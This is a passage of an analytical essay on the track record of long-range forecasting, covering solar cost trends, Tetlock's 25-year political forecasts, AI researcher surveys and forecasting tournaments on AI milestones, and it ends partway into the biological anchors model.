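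Extending the trend worked less well for the amount of solar power than for its cost. Farmer and Lafond calculated in 2015 that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if its growth continued. They contrasted this with an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar panels supplied 16% of electricity in 2050. The 2027 figure is now out of reach. In November 2026 Baumgärtner and Farmer estimated that solar and wind together would supply all useful energy by about 2036 if they kept growing at current rates. This implies a combined share in 2027 of about 16% if both grow at wind's historical rate of 23% a year, or about 4% if both grow at solar's faster rate. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from a steady trend.

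To forecast cost with Wright's law, a forecaster must first predict production. Way and colleagues tested their version on past data using the actual production figures for the later years, so their tests leave out the error that predicting production would add to a real forecast. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast that solar electricity in 2050 will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour if the yearly trend continues, but $12 to $15 under Wright's law with a plausible slowdown in building.

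### Nuclear power and the choice of technologies

The strongest objection to these tests is to their choice of technologies. Like AI Impacts' list of trends, cost databases leave out technologies that never arrived. Farmer and Lafond also selected with hindsight, because they judged which technologies had improved from each full record, including the years their hindcasts treated as unknown. They excluded nuclear power, for example, which a forecaster in 1970 could not have known to do.

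According to Way and colleagues, the costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant after inflation. Coal costs about what it did 140 years ago. Capturing carbon dioxide and storing it underground has become no cheaper in 50 years of commercial use. Novelty is therefore a poor reason to expect a technology's cost to fall as the cost of solar panels has.

Nuclear power is the most awkward case for Wright's law. In the 1970s its production grew about as fast as solar and wind production did later, yet its cost doubled or tripled, so producing more of something does not always make it cheaper. The case is less damaging to trend extrapolation in general, because extending nuclear power's own cost record would have predicted rising costs. Experts did not forecast this rise. They were too pessimistic about solar power but too optimistic about nuclear power, and Farmer and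 Lafond cite evidence that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

One explanation for the difference is that factories make huge numbers of nearly identical panels, which gives manufacturers many chances to improve the process, while each reactor is a large construction project. This is plausible and fits the finding that experts can judge complexity better than cost, but researchers came up with it after they knew how both technologies had turned out.

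The evidence for trend models also comes largely from one group of researchers. J. Doyne Farmer co-wrote the papers led by Nagy, Way and Baumgärtner and wrote another with Lafond, and Way worked on Meng's comparison of trend models with expert judgement. Others can check their data and methods, but a test by sceptics would be stronger evidence than another by the same group.

The first difficulty in applying a trend model to a new technology is deciding whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that forecasts for electrolysers can differ widely at the same learning rate, depending on whether manufacturers learn from one another. Suppose four firms, each with its own design, each increase their total output from one unit to 16. If each firm learns only from its own work, these four doublings at a 20% learning rate bring its cost to 41% of the starting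 level. A fifth firm entering with a new design might start near that 41% or at the original cost, and the learning rate alone does not determine which. A technology like Drexler's assembler has no cost record to extend.

### From a cheap panel to a changed society

The price of a panel is only part of the price of solar electricity. Ignoring storage, the cost per kilowatt-hour is

(investment × yearly capital charge + yearly running cost) ÷ yearly output

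The capital charge is the share of the investment that the owner must pay back to lenders and investors each year. For example, a plant might cost $800 per kilowatt to build, including $260 for the panels, and $8 per kilowatt a year to run, with a capital charge of 8% and a yearly output of 1,500 kilowatt-hours per kilowatt. (These figures are illustrative but within the ranges that Baumgärtner and Farmer report.) Its electricity would cost 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 3.4 cents if the panels were free. In a country where finance is more expensive and the capital charge is 16%, the same plant's electricity would cost about 9 cents.

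For solar power, the cost of everything other than the panels has also been falling by about 12% a year. Wind turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year, but the average cost of the rest of a wind farm has not fallen in almost three decades. Baumgärtner and Farmer therefore expect wind power to cost about $43 per megawatt-hour in 2050 and eventually to level off at about $35. Way and colleagues, who included Farmer, had written in 2022 that they knew of no evidence for cost floors. The wind forecast levels off because it extends the trend of each component, not because it assumes an arbitrary floor as the modellers did. It shows that the total cost can fall steadily even when one part of it is not falling.

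Cost per kilowatt-hour also ignores when the electricity is produced. Solar plants produce nothing at night, so a country that relies on them needs storage or another source of power. The value of one more panel depends on how much of this backup the country has.

Even a perfect forecast of solar costs would not be enough to predict the technology's social effects. Quartz reported in 2021 that renewable energy was spreading more slowly than its falling costs might suggest, because of climate politics and opposition from established energy companies. Someone who knew in 2013 what panels would cost ten years later would still have had to predict how governments, grid operators and owners of coal plants would respond. Attempts to predict when advanced AI will arrive by extrapolating computing trends have a similar limitation.

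## Probability forecasts checked after twenty-five years

Most old technology forecasts lack probabilities, so the best direct evidence on long-range calibration comes from forecasts about world politics. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked specialists and other educated people how likely certain events were over periods of up to 25 years. The last of the 25-year periods ended in 2022.

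### The forecasters and their questions

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) covers 13 forecasters from 1988 and 34 from 1997. Four of the first group counted as experts on nuclear proliferation because they said much of their career had involved nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. The 1997 group rated their own expertise from 1 to 5 and were supposed to choose 4 or 5 only if they had written articles or other analysis on the subject. Eleven qualified as experts on proliferation and nine on border changes. The non-experts were highly educated generalists, not members of the general public.

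Both groups estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would declare itself a nuclear power and confirm this with a test within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about secessions and changes to borders, such as the one between Russia and Ukraine. They spent about a minute on each country and used a scale with steps of ten percentage points. They had to record any probability closer to zero than to 10% as zero, and 65% of all answers were zero.

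India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea were on both lists, so these three countries account for the five of 42 proliferation questions (12%) that ended in a change within 25 years. Nine of the 40 border questions (23%) ended in a change over the same period.

### Where the forecasters beat a simple rule

The table compares the forecasters' Brier scores with two baselines. "No change" gives every event a 0% chance. "Base rate" gives every event a chance equal to the share of events that had happened by that horizon. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so this baseline has an unfair advantage.

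| Questions | Horizon | No change | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation | 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation | 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

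Proliferation experts clearly beat both baselines at 10 and 25 years but only tied them at five years, when the non-experts did slightly worse than someone who answered zero every time. The five-year result depends on a single event, Pakistan's 1998 nuclear tests, to which the experts had given an average probability of 58% and the non-experts 38%. On questions about borders, both groups beat the baselines at every horizon, though only narrowly at 25 years, and expertise made no difference.

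One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the edge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea's first test came nine years later. The experts were also better than non-experts at ruling countries out. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023), a reply to commentators, gives the average 25-year forecasts for each country. Experts gave Taiwan 1% and Japan 5%, while non-experts gave them 7% and 10%. The experts' biggest false alarm was Iran, at 52%.

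The evidence for the experts' advantage is weaker than the published significance tests suggest. Those tests treat 126 combinations of country and horizon as separate observations, but all the changes happened in three countries, and the 5-, 10- and 25-year periods overlap. The result does not depend on Iran, though. When Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, the experts' advantage grew slightly. When they assumed a hypothetical arms race that also included Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, the advantage shrank but did not disappear.

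Calibration was good in every group. The calibration part of the Brier score was 0.002 or 0.003, which means that stated probabilities typically differed from actual frequencies by about five percentage points. Proliferation experts scored better than non-experts almost entirely because of discrimination, the ability to distinguish countries that went nuclear from those that did not. At 25 years, experts gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went nuclear and 9% to the others, while non-experts gave 52% and 13%.

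### Why "no change" is hard to beat

Someone who answers 0% to every question gets a Brier score equal to the share of cases that change. On the 25-year proliferation questions that score is only 0.12, even though the forecaster misses every country that acquired the bomb. Adding countries that were unlikely to build one, such as Iceland and Fiji, would improve the score further. If each list had contained 100 countries instead of 21, with the same five changes, the score would have been 0.025.

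Tetlock and colleagues tried to limit this problem by listing only plausible candidates. But they chose subjects that change slowly, to give long-range forecasters a fair chance, and slow change also makes calibration scores look better. A forecaster who assigned every event a probability of zero would have had a calibration error of only about 0.006 on proliferation. On borders the error would have been about 0.02, so the actual forecasters' 0.002 there is more impressive.

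A rule that no technology will transform the economy in the next ten years would have had an excellent record for most of history, until shortly before the Industrial Revolution. The Brier score penalizes this kind of failure only mildly. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 10% scores 0.81 and one who gave it 1% scores 0.98. Tetlock and colleagues recommend scoring forecasts of catastrophes by minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under this logarithmic score, the penalty doubles from 2.3 for the 10% forecast to 4.6 for the 1% forecast.

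### How accuracy changes with the horizon

The 25-year questions were a side project within Tetlock's study *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), which mostly asked about the next few years. He later wrote that the accuracy of experts in the study had declined toward chance five years out. Figures that Open Philanthropy published with Muehlhauser's 2019 review show a fairly gentle decline. Experts' forecasts for one or two years ahead accounted for about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and their longer forecasts, mostly for three to five years, accounted for about 13%. The typical calibration gap was about 15 percentage points for the shorter forecasts and 16 for the longer ones.

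That is about three times the gap in the 25-year study, although the events were much closer in time. The main reason is probably that the shorter-range questions covered things that change often, such as economic growth and which party controls a legislature. Many of these questions also had three possible answers, so the scores are not perfectly comparable.

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped lead, collected far more forecasts in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, but most looked only one to six months ahead. Muehlhauser reproduces a chart from the project's unpublished fourth-year report. It measures discrimination, the chance that an event that happened received a higher probability than one that did not, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did roughly as well as guessing. Superforecasters,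 who had a record of top accuracy in such tournaments, did substantially better, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thinks this is compatible with their accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer periods, but the chart covers only about a year.

The chart probably exaggerates how much easier the near future is to predict. A reader of Muehlhauser's article pointed out that some of the tournament's questions asked whether an event would happen by a certain date, and these get easier as the date approaches. Suppose an earthquake has a 0.2% chance of striking on any day. With a year left, the chance that it strikes by the deadline is about 52%. If it has not struck with 30 days left, the chance is down to 6%, and the forecaster can be much more confident without knowing any more about earthquakes.

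By the same measure of discrimination, the non-experts' 25-year forecasts scored 0.89 on proliferation and about 0.75 on borders, far above the ordinary tournament forecasters' results for one year ahead. People cannot forecast 25 years ahead better than one year ahead, so the difference must come mainly from the questions. Scores also fall faster with time on some subjects than on others. Between 5 and 25 years, proliferation experts' scores fell only from 0.98 to 0.97, while border forecasters' scores fell from 0.86 to 0.75, a loss of almost a third of their advantage over guessing.

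Some of the error in long-range forecasts comes from mistakes in arithmetic. If an event has a 20% chance of happening in any five-year period, the chance that it happens at least once is 36% over ten years and 67% over 25. Tetlock and colleagues found that most people who gave a chance of 10% or more for the shortest period raised their estimates too little for longer periods. Their statistical test showed no clear effect of expertise on this kind of consistency, although they describe the experts as more consistent.

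They also extended their curves to 50 and 100 years. Just after 50 years, the border forecasters would do no better than always saying 50%, while the proliferation experts would still do much better than that after a century. Each projection rests on three horizons, and always saying 50% is a very weak baseline for rare events.

### Does calibration carry over to technology?

Forecasting skill may transfer between subjects because calibration seems to be partly a general skill. In the 25-year study, people without special knowledge were about as well calibrated as the experts on two subjects with quite different causes. The experts' knowledge improved only their discrimination, and only on one of those subjects. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that training improves accuracy by 8 to 12% and selecting superforecasters improves it by 25 to 40%, though both figures come from short-range questions.

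Evidence from randomised trials, which compare people who receive a treatment or programme with people who do not, points the same way. The economist David Rhys Bernard studied how well people can predict the long-run results of these trials. He paid experienced forecasters to take part, as he explains in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*. The full study collected 25,980 forecasts from 511 people about seven trials that had followed effects for at least five years. Experienced forecasters and academics were more accurate than lay people. But a trial measures the effect of a known treatment on a defined group, which is much simpler to forecast than a new technology's effect on the economy.

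The case against transfer is that new technologies have no stable base rate. A well-calibrated person who knows little about a subject can start from how often similar events have happened, but only if there have been some. The political scientist Daniel Treisman, whose argument Tetlock and colleagues find persuasive, thinks expertise helps most when events have fairly regular causes that outsiders don't easily see. Nuclear proliferation fits this description. By 1988 several countries had built bombs, so experts knew what it took and could ask which other governments had the means and the motive. A forecaster in 1937 trying to predict the first nuclear reactor had no earlier reactors to study, and forecasters of molecular assemblers are in the same position today.

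Bernard and the economist Eva Vivalt discuss this problem in a 2025 book chapter, *What Are the Prospects of Forecasting the Far Future?* According to *When Decay Meets Stakes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, they find that near-term forecasting can be informative but is fragile when the subject or the circumstances change. The essay suggests measuring how fast skill declines in each field and proposes a simple formula:

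skill after h years = e^(−kh)

With k = 0.05, about 61% of forecasting skill remains after ten years and 29% after 25. To estimate k, the essay proposes scoring forecasts of intermediate steps, such as whether governments adopt a safety standard and whether laboratories then report more accidents. Poor forecasting would then show up long before the 25 years were over. A k estimated from forecasts about nuclear proliferation would greatly overstate how much skill remains in forecasts about borders, and nobody knows which of the two subjects a given technology resembles more.

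Rethink Priorities' *Uncertainty over time and Bayesian updating* uses long-run data from trials of social programmes to estimate how quickly forecasts become noisier as their time horizon grows. In a model of this kind, a forecaster should shrink a noisy estimate towards her prior belief. Suppose she initially expects no effect. If the noise has the same variance as her prior, an estimated benefit of 10 should become 5. If a long-range estimate of 100 has 49 times that noise variance, it should become 2. A huge predicted effect can therefore deserve less weight than a modest one nearer in time. But these trials cannot measure the noise in forecasts about a technology that does not exist yet.

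The question in Tetlock's study that most resembles one about transformative technology is about nuclear war, because no war has involved nuclear weapons on both sides and nobody has used one in combat since 1945. In 1997 the proliferation experts put the chance that someone would do so within 25 years at 11% on average, and the non-experts put it at 18%. Nobody did, so the experts got better scores, but a single nuclear attack would have reversed the ranking. If we treat the two averages as rival estimates of the risk, 25 years without an attack favours the experts by a likelihood ratio of only 0.89 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.1.

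People who disagree about such risks therefore cannot expect their track records to resolve the disagreement soon. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months, with rewards for sharing their best arguments. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's views much. The superforecasters had a record of accuracy on short-range questions and the specialists had knowledge of the subject, but neither group had a record of forecasting events like these.

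## Surveys and tournaments on AI progress

The specialists and superforecasters in that tournament also made forecasts about the next few years, and many of those can now be checked. AI researchers have made similar forecasts in large surveys since 2016.

### Three surveys of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, the group that counted sudden jumps in technology, led surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first, which was sent to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (AI Impacts, 2022) covers the second, which used almost the same questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the third, which added researchers from four more publication venues and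 offered each person $50.

The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence", which the researchers defined as unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were to consider only feasibility, not adoption. Each person's answer paired three dates with three probabilities. The researchers fitted a curve to each answer and averaged the curves, and the table shows the year when the average reaches 50%.

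| Survey | Replies (response rate) | Machines better at every task | Machines able to do every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 |

People who answer a survey may differ from people who ignore it. In 2023 the team compared the two groups using public information. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as the average person contacted, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Most such traits had little connection with the dates respondents gave, so the uneven response rates probably didn't distort the results much.

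### How the wording moved the dates

In the last two columns of the table, respondents gave dates about 70 to 100 years later when asked about occupations than when asked about tasks. These dates should be close together, because an occupation consists of tasks, and machines that are better at every task should also be able to do every job.

The two questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks included the instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first considered several jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made automation seem harder. Some may also have imagined employers adopting the machines, despite instructions not to. But none of this easily explains why, in 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected machines to be better at every task within 30 years but gave a median of 109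 years for automating the job of AI researcher.

A second change in wording had a smaller but still large effect. The researchers asked half the respondents when the chance of a milestone would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked the other half how likely the milestone was within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023 the first group expected machines to be better than humans at every task in 17 years, and the second expected it in 34. Grace and colleagues did not know which wording gave more accurate answers, so they weighted the two equally, and the headline date of 2047 depends partly on that choice.

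These effects make it hard to interpret changes over time. The forecast date for AI doing every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but that is less than the 17-year gap between the two ways of asking. In 2019 another team surveyed some of the 2016 respondents again. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports that these respondents' date had moved later, from 2062 to 2076. AI Impacts points out that the 2019 team had changed the definition, so the later date may not mean that respondents had changed their minds.

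It is too early to score these long-range forecasts. The 2016 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would be better than humans at every task by 2025. That did not happen, as one would expect of an event given a 10% chance. The surveys' shorter-range questions are a better test of accuracy.

### Milestones that have come due

The 2016 respondents also forecast 32 narrower milestones. They considered a milestone feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could reach it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Levermore judged in February 2023 that 10 of the 32 had happened, compared with about nine the respondents had expected by then. When Levermore changed the verdict on two milestones, the forecasts' Brier score rose from 0.19 to 0.21.

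The respondents would have scored worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to happen 1.5 times as soon (0.29), so their timing was about right on average. They were less good at judging which milestones would be reached. Someone who knew in hindsight that 31% of the 32 milestones would be reached, and gave each one that chance, would also have scored about 0.21. Levermore rounded many of the respondents' probabilities down, which probably made their score somewhat worse.

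The average hides errors in both directions, since AI had advanced faster than expected at writing text and code but more slowly at games and robotics. A critic commenting on Levermore's post thought that the respondents had been lucky. People in the 2022 survey had placed some milestones about five years away. ChatGPT reached some of these within months, and AI had already reached at least one when they answered.

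The table gives five milestones, chosen to show both kinds of error, so they are not a fair sample of the surveys.

| Milestone | Survey | Even odds by | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best humans at new levels of the game Angry Birds | 2016 | 2019 | Not reached by February 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | Not reached by February 2023 |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | Probably reached in 2023 |
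| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2050 | Reached in 2025 |
| Solve a long-standing mathematics problem without further human input | 2023 | 2050 | Reached or nearly reached in 2026 |

Whether AI has met the standard for essays depends on who marks them. A history teacher gave a ChatGPT essay about whaling 5 out of 9, a pass but not a high grade. Levermore, who had not checked closely, thought the next model, GPT-4, probably did meet the standard. The Putnam result is clearer, because in November 2025 a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, on which the best human had scored 90.

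The last milestone in the table covers problems as famous as the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with the company's model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) reports that two independent groups of Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day.

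Alpöge's announcement, which Zvi reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, shows that the work involved human input. Alpöge chose the line of attack, which combined two ideas from a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Claude then "far outpaced" him. Because of Alpöge's input, a strict scorer would not count this proof towards the 2023 milestone.

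But the researchers had asked when the task would be feasible, and an OpenAI model had already solved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, in October. Even if an AI system needs until 2030 to solve such a problem alone, the forecast of 2050 will have been 20 years too late. The forecast was also hard to reconcile with the rest of the survey, because respondents as a group expected machines to be better than people at every task, including mathematics, three years before they expected a machine to solve one of these problems.

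### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose forecasts of catastrophe are discussed in the previous section, ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, has since scored the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Those 38 questions covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and bioweapons.

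The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later happened. Three were high scores on standard tests: MATH (competition math problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). The fourth was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

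| Result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more, but both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median specialist $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 320,000 tonnes from superforecasters and 600,000 from specialists.

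Specialists in AI and in climate technology both expected faster progress in their fields than the superforecasters did. This made the AI specialists more accurate than the superforecasters and the climate specialists less accurate. The AI specialists' better forecasts may therefore reflect a general tendency of specialists to expect fast progress in their own field, rather than a better understanding of how AI would develop.

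Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat forecasts that assumed no change or extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, though there was only weak evidence that it beat assuming no change and no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

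Trend extrapolation has worked in AI before. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a research agenda by Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020), describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their 1995 textbook, plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965. By extending the line, they correctly predicted that a program would overtake the human champion in 1997. Chess players and programs were rated on the same numerical scale, but no such scale exists for "human-level" AI.

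### Did accuracy predict views on risk?

The organisers hoped to use the short-range results to judge whose long-range forecasts deserved more trust. If the most accurate people had also been the most worried about AI, that would have been some reason to share their worry. The Institute divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and estimates of the long-range risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

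This result favours neither the pessimists nor the optimists. It is also a limited test, because the accuracy score combines AI with subjects such as hydrogen and nuclear weapons. If people who forecast AI well are more worried about it, but no better at forecasting hydrogen prices, a combined score could hide the link between accuracy on AI and worry about it. But scoring the AI questions separately would leave only a few closely related results, too few to rank people reliably.

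The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and specialists 9%. These forecasts differ enough for the outcome to be informative, although the outcome depends on one man's judgement.

### Christiano, Yudkowsky and the Olympiad

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop methods for training AI from human feedback, also publicly disagreed about the Olympiad medal. Christiano expected AI to advance fairly smoothly, with growing economic effects. Yudkowsky expected more abrupt changes and thought that smooth trends were a poor guide to when particular abilities would appear. They wanted a question on which their predictions differed and which would be resolved before the most dramatic events either of them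 expected.

Christiano and Yudkowsky exchanged probabilities in late 2021, and Christiano published them in a post in February 2022. He gave less than 8% to an AI system reaching the gold-medal standard by the 2025 contest, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. The medal therefore favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of at least 2. If no system had reached gold, the ratio would have been about 0.92 ÷ 0.84, or 1.1, in Christiano's favour.

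Christiano had also put the chance of an AI system solving the contest's hardest problem by 2025 at less than 4%. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind systems that reached the gold-medal standard that year solved five of the six problems but not the hardest, so he did better on that forecast.

A ratio of 2 is modest evidence, and it applies most directly to the two men's judgement about AI and mathematics. Yudkowsky did not derive his 16% from a detailed theory of abrupt progress. Both men thought the medal was unlikely, but both gave it a higher probability than the superforecasters did a few months later.

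### The expert panel and its 2026 forecasts

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying the same panel of people repeatedly, which makes it easier to see when they change their minds. The panel includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that most of the forecasts are for much slower progress than the heads of AI companies imply when they warn that superintelligence is imminent. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the other half comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

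One of these forecasts has already come true. The median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The seven include the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Unlike the 2023 survey question, this one allows human help, so Alpöge's part in the proof does not disqualify it.

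The 60% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.16, which looks respectable but ignores the timing. If the experts thought the event equally likely in every year, 60% by 2040 implies less than a 10% chance by the end of 2026. The prize may take longer. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Clay Institute has not decided whether to pay, and Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the institute's rules require a wait of at least two years.

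The Forecasting Research Institute published the panel's more recent forecasts in June 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. Several concern the "time horizon" that the research organisation METR measures, which is the length of software task that an AI model completes with a given success rate, here 80%. Task length is the time a human expert takes. The horizon was about 1.5 hours when the panel answered.

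| Forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | 60% | – | – | Came true in 2026 |
| Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | Closes at the end of the month |
| Even odds of an eight-hour time horizon | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 | Dates still ahead |
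| AI better than top professionals in all mainly non-physical occupations, if it happens this century | 2050 | 2047 | – | Dates still ahead |

In 2022 the superforecasters expected slower AI progress than the specialists did. By 2026 they expected an eight-hour horizon two years sooner. They may have learned from their earlier errors, or they may be following the trend in METR's measurements more closely. Membership also differed between the 2022 and 2026 panels, which could explain some of the change.

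The experts' forecasts imply a sharp slowdown. They expected the horizon to more than double, from 1.5 to 3.4 hours, in roughly eight months. Another increase of about the same proportion would take it to eight hours, but they gave even odds of reaching that only by 2030. At the earlier rate, it would happen in 2027. There may be good reasons to expect a slowdown, such as a shortage of computing power. But the tournament forecasters failed to beat simple trends, so the experts should need a strong reason to depart from this one.

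A panel's answers can also be misread. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* initially misreported one question, an error that is discussed in the comments and that the Institute later corrected. The question asked people to predict other people's judgements, so the answers were not probabilities of the events themselves. Someone who expects 30% of a panel to say that AI progress has been rapid does not necessarily give rapid progress a 30% chance.

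### Did the errors run one way?

On mathematics and language, nearly all the errors came from expecting AI progress too late. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky remarked that a week earlier forecasters had still been expecting it in 2035. On robotics and games, the 2016 respondents tended to expect progress too soon. The record up to 2026 therefore does not justify moving every AI forecast to an earlier date.

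The timing of the check also exaggerates the pattern. In 2026, events can prove a forecast of 2050 too late but not too early, so a list of distant forecasts that have already been settled will contain only ones that were too late. A fairer test starts with all the milestones whose median forecast dates have passed. The 2016 respondents expected 20 of their 32 milestones to be feasible within ten years, so someone could now score all 20 without this distortion. Levermore's earlier check was closer to that test and found little overall error in either direction.

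Even so, the mathematics results came very early by the forecasters' own estimates. In 2016, the median respondent gave AI only a 10% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants by 2031. One such surprise could be bad luck, and the others are not independent of it, because a single improvement in AI's ability to reason through problems with checkable answers would have helped with MATH, the Olympiad, the Putnam and the Riemann hypothesis.

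The strength of the evidence from the tournament's four AI results depends heavily on how correlated they were. If they were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If the least likely result guaranteed the other three, the chance would be 2.3%. Treating the four as independent gives a likelihood ratio of about 65 to 1 in favour of the specialists over the superforecasters, while treating them as a single typical result gives only about 3 to 1.

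A simple formula covers the cases in between. If the errors on n questions are equally variable and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is as informative as

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent errors. With a correlation of 0.8, four questions are worth about 1.2 independent ones and ten are also worth about 1.2. However many more questions someone adds, the total never exceeds 1.25. The true correlation is unknown, but another Olympiad medal or another famous proof would clearly add much less than the first.

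Yudkowsky pointed out that, after earlier AI proofs, people could reasonably ask whether AI had just solved the famous problems that happened to suit it. But he argued that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously powerful AI. If he is right, the Riemann proof has much less of the selection effect that comes from picking a milestone afterwards, which weakens the Stradivarius example.

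Naming a milestone in advance does not show that it measures what people thought it would. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the mathematical proof to work for anything with a definite test, including much of AI research. *Understanding AI* takes seriously the opposite possibility, that AI could solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. More mathematical results will do little to show which view is right. The tournament's 2030 questions include how many people in rich countries are working or looking for work, and what share of the American economy comes from software and information services. The answers will depend on much more than AI, but they are closer to what people mean by a transformation of the economy.

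## Biological anchors, AI 2027 and the sceptics' forecasts

When a survey respondent's date for advanced AI turns out wrong, nobody can tell which assumption caused the error. A few forecasters have published their reasoning along with their dates. The most influential example is the "biological anchors" model, which Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy circulated in 2020. It estimates when a developer could afford to train transformative AI.

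### How the biological anchors model works

Researchers measure the computation used to train an AI model in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

Cotra first asked how many operations it would take to train a transformative system with 2020 methods. Nobody knew, so she made several guesses based on biology, which she called anchors. Some started from the computation a human brain performs, and the largest was the computation performed by all animal nervous systems over evolutionary history. For the brain-based anchors, she also considered whether the AI would have to plan over seconds, weeks or years, since training for longer tasks takes more computation. She then weighted the anchors and combined them into one wide range.

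Next she projected three trends, which together determine the growth of "effective compute":

yearly growth = growth in spending × growth in operations per dollar × growth in algorithmic efficiency

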